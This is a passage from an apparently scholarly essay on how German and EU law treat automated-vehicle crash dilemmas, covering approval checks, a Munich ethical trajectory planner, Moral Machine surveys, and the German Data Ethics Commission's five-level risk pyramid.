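Even if the European Commission copied the German sentence, it did not visibly adopt the German reason for it. The ethics commission's report discusses the ban on distinguishing people by personal characteristics alongside the aircraft judgment and the limits of the constitutional state. In the regulation, the ban is a technical requirement that an engineer in Spain or Finland can apply without knowing the object formula. This made the ban easier to adopt, but it also means that the regulation doesn't show that the Union accepts the German view of offsetting.

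### How an approval authority would check the clause

The German Act relies heavily on the manufacturer's own assurances. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets all the conditions in section 1e(2), including the one on weighting. It must also submit a safety concept, a description of the vehicle's functions and a catalogue of test scenarios. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport gave the Federal Motor Transport Authority stronger powers over vehicles already on the market. The authority can demand access to software and algorithms, and it must revoke the permit if the manufacturer made a false declaration or the vehicles no longer meet the conditions.

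The European procedure also begins with documents, in which the manufacturer describes how the system perceives its surroundings and makes decisions, explains its safety concept, and affirms that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the documents, audits the manufacturer's safety management, and runs spot checks and tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer may keep confidential material on its own premises but must make it available for inspection.

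In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) give non-binding guidance on how manufacturers can show that they comply. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, with experts from its working group on motor vehicles. Under the heading for emergency operation, which covers both clauses on dilemmas, they state that they offer no guidance. They give the same answer for nearly every other point in Annex II, so this does not show that they thought the clauses unimportant.

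The exception is overall safety, which Ciuffo and colleagues discuss at length. The regulation suggests, as one possible benchmark, no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. They explain how a manufacturer might replace this with a better figure for its own service, for example by comparing a robotaxi with ordinary taxis. An authority therefore has numbers and methods for judging the total risk, but no agreed test for whether a program weights people by age.

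It could still devise a test. An auditor could ask which categories the perception software distinguishes, and whether any of them affects the choice of manoeuvre once a collision is unavoidable. Testers could run the same simulated emergency twice, once with a younger adult and once with an older person of the same size and speed, and see whether the car behaves differently. Such tests would work only to the extent that the software's decisions can be traced or repeated.

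Accident records would help less. The European Commission requires the system to log collisions and the start and end of emergency operation, with the time, position and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not require the system to log manoeuvres it rejected. After a fatal crash, investigators might therefore know where the car went and when it started to brake, but not whom it would have hit if it had chosen a different manoeuvre.

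### The law and the roads in 2026

The European regulation at first let manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the Union, under a scheme that exempted them from some other approval rules. The Commission had planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, dated 3 March 2026, takes the first step by setting additional safety requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space and parks itself. According to the recitals, the technology and the UN rules on steering and braking have advanced far enough to lift the limit for this use.

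It leaves Annex II unchanged, so valet parking systems must meet both the new requirements and the existing ones, including the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. The first driverless function that manufacturers can sell in unlimited numbers operates at very low speed in car parks, where a car can nearly always stop. In March, the Commission did not lift the limit on numbers for robotaxis and shuttles, which are much more likely to face a real dilemma. It also changed several definitions to match the evolving UN framework, so it expects further rules for these systems to develop internationally.

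Germany has few such vehicles, so its law on dilemmas, the most detailed of any country's, has had little use in practice. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association, describes the move from trials to regular operation as stalled, while other countries deploy driverless services much faster. Bitkom is lobbying for rules that are cheaper and easier to apply, so it has an interest in describing Germany as behind.

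Britain and the United States have no such clause. The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Writing in 2023, Kirchmair found no rule on dilemmas in US federal or state law. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless vehicle to comply with traffic law and, if its system fails, to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. These laws regulate how safe the vehicle is but do not specify whom it should protect when it cannot protect everyone.

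### Whether the law should say more about numbers

European law is more specific than that, but it also leaves open what a car should do when it must hit either three people or one. The 2020 expert group, Bonnefon and colleagues, had defended such restraint. They presented their work as a continuation of the German commission's and included dignity among their principles, defining it as a worth that nobody may trade for other ends, but they declined to define the right outcome of every dilemma.

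They gave two main reasons. First, it may be impermissible, on grounds of dignity among others, to let a car actively choose to collide with a particular person. Second, the effects of each manoeuvre are usually so uncertain that it is hard even to identify when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. They concluded that the car's behaviour is acceptable by default if it followed the ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

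The most relevant principles concern how risk is distributed over time. The group required that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or motorcyclists, should face more danger from automated vehicles than from a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving. This is close to the weaker version of the German commission's condition, under which everyone's risk must fall, but not necessarily by the same amount. The regulation did not adopt the group's requirement. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the *overall* level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a human driver, so a lower risk for one category could offset a higher risk for another. The rule on outsiders would cover some of these cases, but not a program that shifts danger from cyclists to pedestrians.

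Kirchmair thinks the restraint goes too far. He starts from the state's duty under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights to take precautions against deadly risks. He argues that companies and private individuals may not decide who lives and who dies, except in emergencies such as self-defence. But if the law requires only that a car reduce harm and ignore personal characteristics, many different programs comply, and the manufacturer chooses among them. He also doubts that manufacturers will face the problem openly, since no answer to a dilemma helps sell cars.

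Kirchmair argues that if the law forbade programs to count victims, the state would let the larger group die although the car could have saved it. If the law required counting, the state would share responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. A program that always stays in its lane, or chooses at random, would kill more people over many accidents than one that counts victims. Since every option affects somebody's right to life, he argues that the legislature has to choose one and justify it. He reads Article 2 as neither requiring nor forbidding a program that counts victims, but thinks the duty to protect life may well favour saving the larger group, even if someone in the smaller one is almost certain to die.

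That last step is the weakest. Kirchmair distinguishes cars from hijacked aircraft mainly because a crash involves a risk of death rather than certain death, so his argument loses much of its support where death is nearly certain. A German lawyer who accepts the aircraft judgment would object at this point.

His argument about manufacturers is harder to answer because the expert group's solution does not address it. A car can comply with every principle for distributing risk between pedestrians, cyclists and occupants and still need an instruction for choosing between hitting three pedestrians and hitting one. Kirchmair also notes that the regulation's duty to "minimise risks" could be read as already requiring the car to steer towards the smaller group. If the Court of Justice adopted that reading, Union law would require what rule 9 prohibited, and the Federal Constitutional Court has reserved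 the right to stop German authorities from applying Union law in violation of Article 1(1).

Germany could not easily avoid the conflict by restoring the ban on offsetting for vehicles with European approval. The regulation lets member states set rules for how these vehicles circulate and operate in traffic, but a rule about whom the software may steer towards looks more like a requirement for the system itself, which the Union sets.

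There is also a political case for leaving the question open. The German commission's fourteen members could not agree on it, and the constitutional traditions of the 27 EU states differ more than those members did. In Austria, for instance, the legal scholar Iris Eisenberger argues that programs that minimise deaths violate dignity, while others there disagree. If the regulation had needed to settle this first, it might never have passed, and the ban on using personal characteristics would have been lost with it.

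None of these reasons requires the manufacturer's choice to stay secret. The expert group itself recommended a duty to explain how automated vehicles behave. Lawmakers could make manufacturers publish whether their programs take the number of potential victims into account, without dictating that choice. Passengers, pedestrians and courts would then at least know what the companies had decided.

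## Whether vehicles can follow the rule and whether the public agrees with it

Several times a second, the motion-planning software in an automated car generates possible paths for the next few seconds and scores each one. For each person nearby, it multiplies the estimated probability of a collision on that path by the estimated harm. If a path carries a 10 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, and such an impact would seriously injure her half the time, her risk of serious injury is 5 per cent. The car takes the path with the best score. The software hardly ever chooses between certain deaths, so the legal ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics has to apply to small risks spread over several people. Someone's age or build could affect the estimated probability of a collision or the estimated harm.

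### The Munich planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe an open-source planner that they built at the Technical University of Munich. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. The planner builds on a risk formula that Geisslinger published in 2021 with colleagues including Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist on the German ethics commission.

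A neural network predicts where other road users will go, as a spread of probabilities around the likeliest path. The planner turns this into a collision probability. It then estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed. For road user A, hit by B, that change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle of collision. The harm is

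H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records and reflect how often such an impact causes serious injury, depending on where it strikes. Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, gender and quality of life, citing the ethics committees and the law in many countries.

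The planner first sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, so a car might stay behind a group of cyclists instead of overtaking them. It scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress, so in normal driving it trades small risks to people against travel time, as human drivers do. If no acceptable path is left, it uses only the risk score, which has four parts.

| Part of the risk score | What it measures |
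|---|---|
| Total risk | The average of everyone's risk |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between each pair of people |
| Worst-off person | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable |
| Responsibility | A deduction from total risk for people who helped to cause the danger |

The first part allows offsetting in the German sense, because a lower risk for two people can make up for a higher risk for a third. The second and third parts are meant to limit this offsetting. But the third ignores probability, so a remote chance of a terrible crash can count for more than a nearly certain moderate crash. The team reduces this effect by raising the harm to a power greater than 1, which shrinks values below 1.

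The deduction for responsibility is the most delicate part. The planner works out which areas each person could reach without breaking traffic rules, and gives less weight to the risk to someone who could be hit only outside those areas. Motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the deduction remove a person's risk completely, and they concede that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. Someone who steps off a kerb without looking is much less responsible for the danger than the hijackers in the aircraft judgment. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, note that the Act does not define personal characteristics, and they doubt that obeying the law is one like age or ethnicity. If they are right, the Act's ban would not apply to this deduction.

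The printed formula also seems to contain a slip, because it divides total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the deduction. With five people present, if the deduction were more than a fifth, putting the responsible person in more danger would improve that part of the score, which is the opposite of what the team says it intends.

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from a public collection, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight and compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish one did and put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at clearly lower risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk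 than anyone else. The benefit to them largely disappeared when the team added up the harm from the simulated crashes, which the team attributes to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The team left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

### Whose estimate of the risk

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, replied that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. When they do, a weighted sum still produces an answer, but the answer depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and his colleagues left to a future social consensus.

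A newer criticism is that the risk estimates take only the car's perspective. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may see that driver clearly while the driver doesn't know the car is there. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports a test of a planner in 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. The planner could minimise risk as the car estimates it, as other road users would estimate it, or as an average of the two. Compared with using only the car's estimate, using the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Using only the other road users' perspective gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

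These risks are modelled, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car's movements. The passengers' extra risk may breach the commission's condition that everyone's risk must fall, depending on whether one compares the car with a selfish car or with a human driver.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) cites the Munich planner as earlier work and argues that vehicles need to behave ethically in everyday driving as well as in rare, high-risk situations.

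### How age can matter without a weight

In an invented example, a car cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, each of two pedestrians has a 50 per cent chance of being hit and, if hit, a 40 per cent chance of dying, so each faces a 20 per cent risk of death. If it swerves, the pedestrians are safe, but a cyclist faces a 30 per cent risk of death. The passengers are safe either way. If the harm model also accounts for the pedestrians' old age, it raises their chance of dying if hit to 70 per cent, and so their risk of death to 35 per cent each.

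| Invented example | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.40 | 0.30 | Swerve |
| Highest individual risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | Brake |
| Total risk, age included | 0.70 | 0.30 | Swerve |
| Highest individual risk, age included | 0.35 | 0.30 | Swerve |

A planner that minimises total risk swerves whether or not it includes age. If the planner instead minimises the highest individual risk, it brakes when it ignores age and swerves when it includes age. Including the pedestrians' age then puts the cyclist in danger, although the program does not assign a different value to old people's lives.

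The Munich planner would ignore the pedestrians' age, which also has a drawback. If they are old, its estimate of 20 per cent is wrong, and the car steers towards the two people in most danger, whom the rule is meant to protect.

The EU regulation's ban on weighting in point 2.1.1.1 conflicts with its call in point 2.1.2 to consider vulnerability. Applying point 2.1.2 only before a crash becomes unavoidable does not fully remove the conflict, because that point also covers mitigation, which includes making an unavoidable crash less severe.

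A manufacturer could reply that predicting an injury does not weight anyone's life, and this reading would give point 2.1.2 a practical effect. But if an authority replaced an older pedestrian with a younger one in a simulation, the car would change direction, and the cyclist's family would see little difference between predicting injuries and valuing lives. The prohibition is also worded more strongly, since it uses "shall not" while the point on vulnerability uses only "should".

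It is probably better to define vulnerability by how people are travelling. Elsewhere in the same annex, the European Commission gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. People on foot have no vehicle around them to protect them, whatever their age, and they stop being pedestrians when they get into a car. The Munich harm model already makes this distinction. The distinction is imperfect, because the annex also lists wheelchair users among road users, and using a wheelchair usually indicates a disability. Body size can also affect the calculation through mass, but only slightly. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 30-kilogram child, the formula gives a change in speed only about 3 per cent greater than for a 75-kilogram adult.

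Designers can also protect frail people without identifying them, by making cars equally cautious around everyone. In its 2026 rules for automated valet parking, the European Commission requires cars to keep a safe distance based on the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and caps their speed at 30 kilometres an hour. This protects a child even if the software never classifies her as one. On a fast road, the same approach would mean much slower driving, and it would not help with a choice between two people already in danger.

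### What the sensors can tell, and the case for braking

For now, an age-sensitive harm model would have little reliable information to use. Hölzer (2025) writes in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. He works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg.

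A car can treat people unequally even if its program leaves out personal characteristics. Hölzer points out that small people are harder for sensors to detect, and that image recognition works less well for groups who rarely appear in the training data. A car that detects children later has less time to brake for them. To correct this, engineers have to label children in the data and measure how well the system detects them. A strict reading of the commission's rule 9 could hinder this work, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower European ban on weighting.

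Hölzer proposes that in a dilemma the car should brake and stay in its lane by default. He relies on UN Regulation 157, which covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over. The regulation allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with someone else in the car's new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. In the invented example, a car following these conditions would not be allowed to swerve towards a cyclist who would then face a 30 per cent risk of death. It would brake whether the pedestrians were aged 20 or 80, so the conflict over vulnerability would not arise.

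The default is easy to specify and test, and it suits software that cannot predict what will happen after a swerve. But Hölzer presents it as appropriate only until vehicles can manage these uncertainties. As predictions improve, braking will more often mean knowingly accepting the greater total risk (0.40 instead of 0.30 in the example).

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched an online game called the Moral Machine. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car could not avoid killing someone, and the user chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each choice killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

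*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from users in 233 countries and territories. It estimated how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival when the other factors also varied. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than that of old ones, so users spared the younger side about three times in four. Users also favoured women, fit people, people of higher status and people who obeyed the law. Nearly half a million users gave personal details such as their age, income and religion, and none of these reversed a preference, so older users also tended to spare the young.

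The strength of the preferences varied between countries, 130 of which the team sorted into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence. France was in the Southern cluster and many other European countries were in the third, "Western" cluster, so a rule that followed national preferences would have varied even within the EU. Users in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and those in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers.

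The team compared these results with the German commission's rules. The priority for human life over animals matched public preferences, but the ban on distinctions by age clearly did not. The team warned that a government that refuses to let cars favour children must explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. It did not conclude that governments should allow cars to favour children.

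The users had chosen to take part, so they did not represent their countries' populations. The game also presented every death and every person's age as certain, whereas a real planner would have only estimates. Its most serious weakness was that it gave users no way to say the car should ignore age.

### When people could choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people answer differently when they can choose equal treatment. They questioned 2,352 people from broadly representative American and British samples. One half had to choose which group to save, as in the Moral Machine, and gave answers similar to those in that study. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the first half, 87.7 per cent saved women over men. In the second, 97.9 per cent wanted men and women treated equally, and about 80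 per cent wanted the same for children and the elderly.

In a further study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who they were. Bigman and Gray imagined that the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white people. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

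The Moral Machine researchers replied that the third option had an unfair advantage because its wording did not mention killing. They suggested "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" as an equally accurate description. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell on several questions but remained high for gender, fitness and status. On the question about obeying the law, however, 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed it.

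The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most wanted equality for gender, fitness and status but still favoured the young. These answers were not fully independent of the original game, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices. The evidence that the public opposes weighting by gender or status is therefore strong, but the evidence on age depends on how researchers ask the question.

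Whether Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to save the larger group is also disputed. In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair wrote that even with an equality option, 81.6 per cent wanted to save the larger group and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Based on the supplementary material for the second study, Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair may have reversed the two figures. He is probably wrong. The Moral Machine team described the question about numbers as the only one in the first study on which equality was not the most frequent answer, and Bigman and Gray named lawfulness as the only substantial change in the second. A reversal on numbers would have been a much bigger change.

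### What a majority can settle

In Germany, the ban on weighting lives by age follows from the dignity guarantee, which is meant to protect people even from a majority willing to sacrifice them. None of these surveys can show whether the ban is justified. Anyone who defends it by citing the 80 per cent who want equal treatment would have to give it up if the next survey had a different result.

Older users shared the preference for the young, so it is not simply prejudice or self-interest. It is also defensible, because everyone who is old was once young, and a rule that always favoured the young could improve each person's chances of reaching old age. The commission accepted a very similar ex ante argument for reducing the number of victims but ruled it out for age. These two positions are consistent only if dignity forbids ranking people by age even when the ranking would have been in everyone's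 interest. In that case, appealing to everyone's interest cannot be enough to justify counting victims either.

Paulo and Kirchmair give public opinion a larger role. According to Hölzer, they assess how far a policy fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and use human rights to break ties. On age, the surveys conflict and so do the theories, since a Kantian would forbid the distinction and a utilitarian would favour people with more years ahead of them. The right not to suffer discrimination therefore breaks the tie against using age. Under the German doctrine, dignity excludes options before anyone consults the public. If the surveys and theories had agreed on sparing the young, human rights could have changed the result in Paulo and Kirchmair's method only if they could also act as a veto.

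Opinion research is still useful to lawmakers who accept the ban. It can show them which outcomes will cause outrage and need explaining in advance. The sliders also revealed a bias towards high-status people, which users rejected once they could see it. A lasting backlash could put the EU ban at risk, because it is in a technical annex that the Commission can amend, which makes it easier to change than the German guarantee.

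Public preferences are most useful for deciding whether cars should consider the number of potential victims. The legislation does not address this, and the preference for saving more people persisted through most changes in the questions. A parliament that required cars to consider the number could reasonably cite that support, but could not use it to rebut a pedestrian's claim before the Federal Constitutional Court that the program violated her dignity.

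## The Data Ethics Commission and the five levels of risk

The 2017 ethics commission dealt only with vehicles. On 18 July 2018 the German government set up a second body, the Data Ethics Commission, to advise on algorithms and data in general, including credit scores and online prices. It had one year to propose ethical guidelines and specific recommendations. On 23 October 2019 it presented a 240-page opinion with 75 recommendations. The commission put human dignity first among its principles, but its main proposal for algorithms was to regulate them according to how much harm they might do.

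### The members

The governing parties had announced the commission in their coalition agreement early in 2018, hoping that clear ethical rules would speed up digital development and settle conflicts over data. Marit Hansen, a member and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, wrote in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (*FIfF-Kommunikation*, 2020) that few members had thorough training in ethics and that lawyers outnumbered people from any other discipline. The commission met every month for at least two days and adopted all its recommendations by consensus.

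The Data Ethics Commission's sixteen members included computer scientists, a theologian, data protection officials and the president of the Federation of German Industries. Its chairs were Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist who also led the European Group on Ethics. Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department, was also a member, so at least one Brussels official knew the proposals before the public did.

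The Data Ethics Commission shared few members with the driving commission. Dirk Heckmann sat on both, and the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) had a seat on each. Neither Di Fabio, who chaired the driving commission, nor Hilgendorf, who led its work on unavoidable harm, was a member of the new commission.

### Dignity as the first principle

The Data Ethics Commission listed seven principles: dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. It wrote that dignity presupposes the "unconditional value of every human being" and prohibits practices such as the total digital monitoring of a person and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion.

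The example of total monitoring closely follows the microcensus order of 1969, in which the Federal Constitutional Court barred the state from cataloguing someone's whole personality. The examples of humiliation go further than the early judgments, which concerned what the state does to people. Online, companies are more likely than the state to deceive people. The wording covers only deception that humiliates, which excludes most misleading advertisements.

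In its first recommendation, the commission called for measures against "ethically indefensible" uses of data. Some of its examples are close to the object formula, such as total surveillance, profiling that threatens a person's integrity and the targeted exploitation of vulnerabilities. Others are ordinary consumer problems, such as making it hard for customers to switch suppliers. The commission thought existing law could prevent many of these practices and that the authorities had used it too little, especially against the largest companies.

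The commission also wrote that new technology requires "new balancing exercises" among the values and rights in the Basic Law and the Charter. Such balancing is standard German doctrine for most rights but not for dignity, an exception the commission did not spell out.

### How the pyramid works

The commission called its scheme a criticality pyramid. A system's criticality depends on its potential for harm, meaning how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

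Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly individuals could suffer, how many people the system affects and what it does to society as a whole. Likelihood depends on how large a part the software plays in the decision, how complex the decision is and whether anyone can reverse its effects. Both can also depend on who operates the system. A credit score from a firm that nearly every bank consults can do more damage than the same score from a small lender, because a rejected customer has few other banks to try.

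The commission wanted regulators to assess the whole system of software, data and people. Hansen's article gives the example of a spam filter. Few users understand how their filter works, but they don't lose any email if it moves suspicious messages to a folder instead of deleting them.

The table sets out the five levels. Its examples come from *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions.

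| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures | Drinks dispenser |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, checks after the system is in use | Dynamic pricing in an online shop |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly a licence before use | Personalised pricing |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter oversight and transparency, possibly through a live interface for the authorities | Credit scoring by a near-monopoly |
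| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

The difference between dynamic and personalised pricing shows what moves a system up a level. With dynamic pricing, the price of a train ticket rises for everybody as the train fills up. With personalised pricing, two people who look at the same ticket at the same moment see different prices because the seller has different profiles of them. Personalised pricing can discriminate and is hard for customers to detect.

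At level 4, an operator might have to publish the factors in its calculation, their relative weights, the data it uses and the decision-making model. Under such a duty, the credit agency SCHUFA could not have withheld its weightings as a trade secret.

The commission listed the factors that should count in assessing risk but gave no weights or thresholds, and it asked the legislature to develop a uniform assessment scheme. This probably made consensus easier, since members could agree on five levels without agreeing on where a particular product belonged.

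### What puts a system at the top

Recommendation 42 calls for a complete or partial ban on applications with an "untenable" potential for harm, but does not mention dignity. The Data Ethics Commission defined potential for harm by likelihood and severity, so the ban applies at the top of the same scale that has the drinks dispenser at its lowest level.

Dignity could still affect the result. The commission wanted the legislature to base the assessment scheme on the commission's ethical and legal principles, which begin with dignity. The German word for the top level, *unvertretbar*, describes something that nobody can justify, not just something very large. The commission used nearly the same word for the data practices in its first recommendation. A legislature could therefore put every violation of dignity at level 5, however low it scored otherwise. The commission left that decision to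 the legislature.

Suppose an employer records everything one employee says, writes and does, at work and at home, and stores the recordings so securely that they never leak. If the harm is misuse of the recordings, it is very unlikely, and good security moves the system down the pyramid. If the recording itself is the harm, it is certain to occur, but severity depends partly on the number of people affected, which here is only one. Under the object formula, one person is enough for a violation of dignity, however securely the recordings are stored.

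Autonomous weapons are a poor test because both kinds of reasoning can support a ban. The weapons could kill many people by mistake. Many opponents also argue that a machine that selects human targets treats them as objects, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Only the second argument would still apply if the weapons became very accurate.

Like the home surveillance judgment of 2004, the pyramid combines an absolute prohibition with a proportionality test for everything else, so the commission could consistently invoke dignity and recommend regulation by risk. But the Federal Constitutional Court defined the protected core by the kind of conversation the police would overhear, regardless of how serious the offence was, whereas the commission defined its top level by the amount of harm. As the recommendations are worded, level 5 covers unacceptable harm, which can include violations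 of dignity, so a legislature that followed them could ban too little without noticing.

### Limits that do not depend on the level

The commission also proposed rules that apply regardless of a system's potential for harm. Operators should always disclose that a machine is involved if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically problematic way. The European Group on Ethics, under Woopen, had derived a similar limit from dignity in 2018. Courts and legislatures may use algorithms only for peripheral tasks, a rule the commission based on judicial independence and the democratic process.

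The Data Ethics Commission also rejected proposals to give highly autonomous systems legal personality. It called such proposals ethically indefensible so far as they assume that humans and machines are equivalent. This is perhaps the opinion's most categorical statement, and it concerns the status of machines rather than how people are treated.

However, the commission recommended replacing the GDPR's "prohibitory principle" on decisions made solely by machine (Article 22) with a more flexible framework adapted to risk.

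The commission distinguished three kinds of decision: those a system makes automatically, those a person formally makes but with little real choice, and those in which a person merely uses the system's results. Article 22 mainly concerned the first kind, though the other two can affect people almost as much. The commission therefore wanted protection for all three and was willing to loosen the rule in return. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 later extended Article 22 to some of the other cases without relaxing the prohibition, so the commission had underestimated how broadly a court could interpret the existing rule.

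### Blurry categories

AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the proposals but found parts of them "blurry", according to *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019). The organization expected new questions about how to develop the model for sorting systems, since thousands of systems were already in use and several might fall between categories.

The Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* collects academics' reactions from the day the commission's report was published. A professor of media and algorithms in Paderborn supported the commission's approach but doubted that five simple levels could cover all the relevant differences. He noted that the commission had added special requirements for courts and online media. A computer scientist in Münster asked who would set the levels and whether that process would be democratic. He also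 asked whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data it learns from, since the data can determine how the algorithm behaves.

In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the digital industry association Bitkom complained that even the algorithm in a drinks machine now had a potential for harm, and predicted excessive regulation. The complaint was unfair, because the commission had put such machines at the level where the potential for harm is zero or negligible and no special measures are required. But Bitkom had a point about presentation, since the scheme ranks every program by the damage it might do and leaves out its benefits. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually defends technology companies, was harsher. In a statement that Meyer quotes, she wrote that EU AI legislation inspired by the recommendations would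 be a blueprint for failing in the digital economy.

In the same article, Hansen replied that regulation also helps companies, because they then know what guarantees to demand from their suppliers. This answers Chivot's criticism better than AlgorithmWatch's, since a company that cannot tell which risk level applies to it does not know which guarantees it needs. Wendehorst's slides for a January 2024 talk, *Datenethikkommission revisited* (2024), describe the classification as open to review and based on a catalogue of criteria. But a reviewer would need the finished catalogue, which the commission had left to the legislature.

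A different defence is that the levels do not have to be exact. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) compare ways of classifying AI systems and use the German scheme as their main example of a "ladder", on which obligations rise with risk. They think a ladder should offer practical guidance and need not fix hard thresholds. A ladder's advantages are that it considers how people use a system, fits into organisations' existing procedures and does not become outdated when the technology changes. They also warn that managers under pressure to cut costs may understate the risks of their own projects.

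Their defence works well for the middle of the pyramid, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company or less information for the public. It works much less well for level 5, because people need to be able to tell what is banned before they build it. A category based on kinds of conduct, such as total monitoring of a person, also has unclear boundaries, but lawyers can argue about them without estimating probabilities.

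The German commission had asked for a specific method for calculating risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that EU lawmakers defined their own risk levels from the top down, and that neither the impact assessment for the Act nor the European Commission's later guidelines contain such a method.

### The European expert guidelines

The commission considered European law from the start. In Recommendation 43, it proposed an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, with general rules based on criticality and more detailed rules for particular sectors. But similar ideas were already circulating in Brussels.

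In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, six months before the German opinion. On dignity, the guidelines come close to the object formula. They call for treating people as moral subjects, rather than merely as "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". They base this on European and international fundamental rights, and for the meaning of dignity they cite an article by the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden rather than a German judgment.

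Under the same guidelines, developers should also reduce each risk in proportion to its size, which Mökander and colleagues treat as a forerunner of the levels of risk. So the European experts had combined the language of dignity with graded risk before the German commission published its version.

The group had more trouble with absolute limits. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in Mainz and a member, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In April 2019 he complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had removed the term under pressure from other members, many of whom came from industry. The published text instead uses the term "critical concerns", which include autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. In June 2019 the group went further in a second paper. It recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals and making regulation stricter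 as the probability and impact of a risk increase.

### The White Paper and Germany's reply

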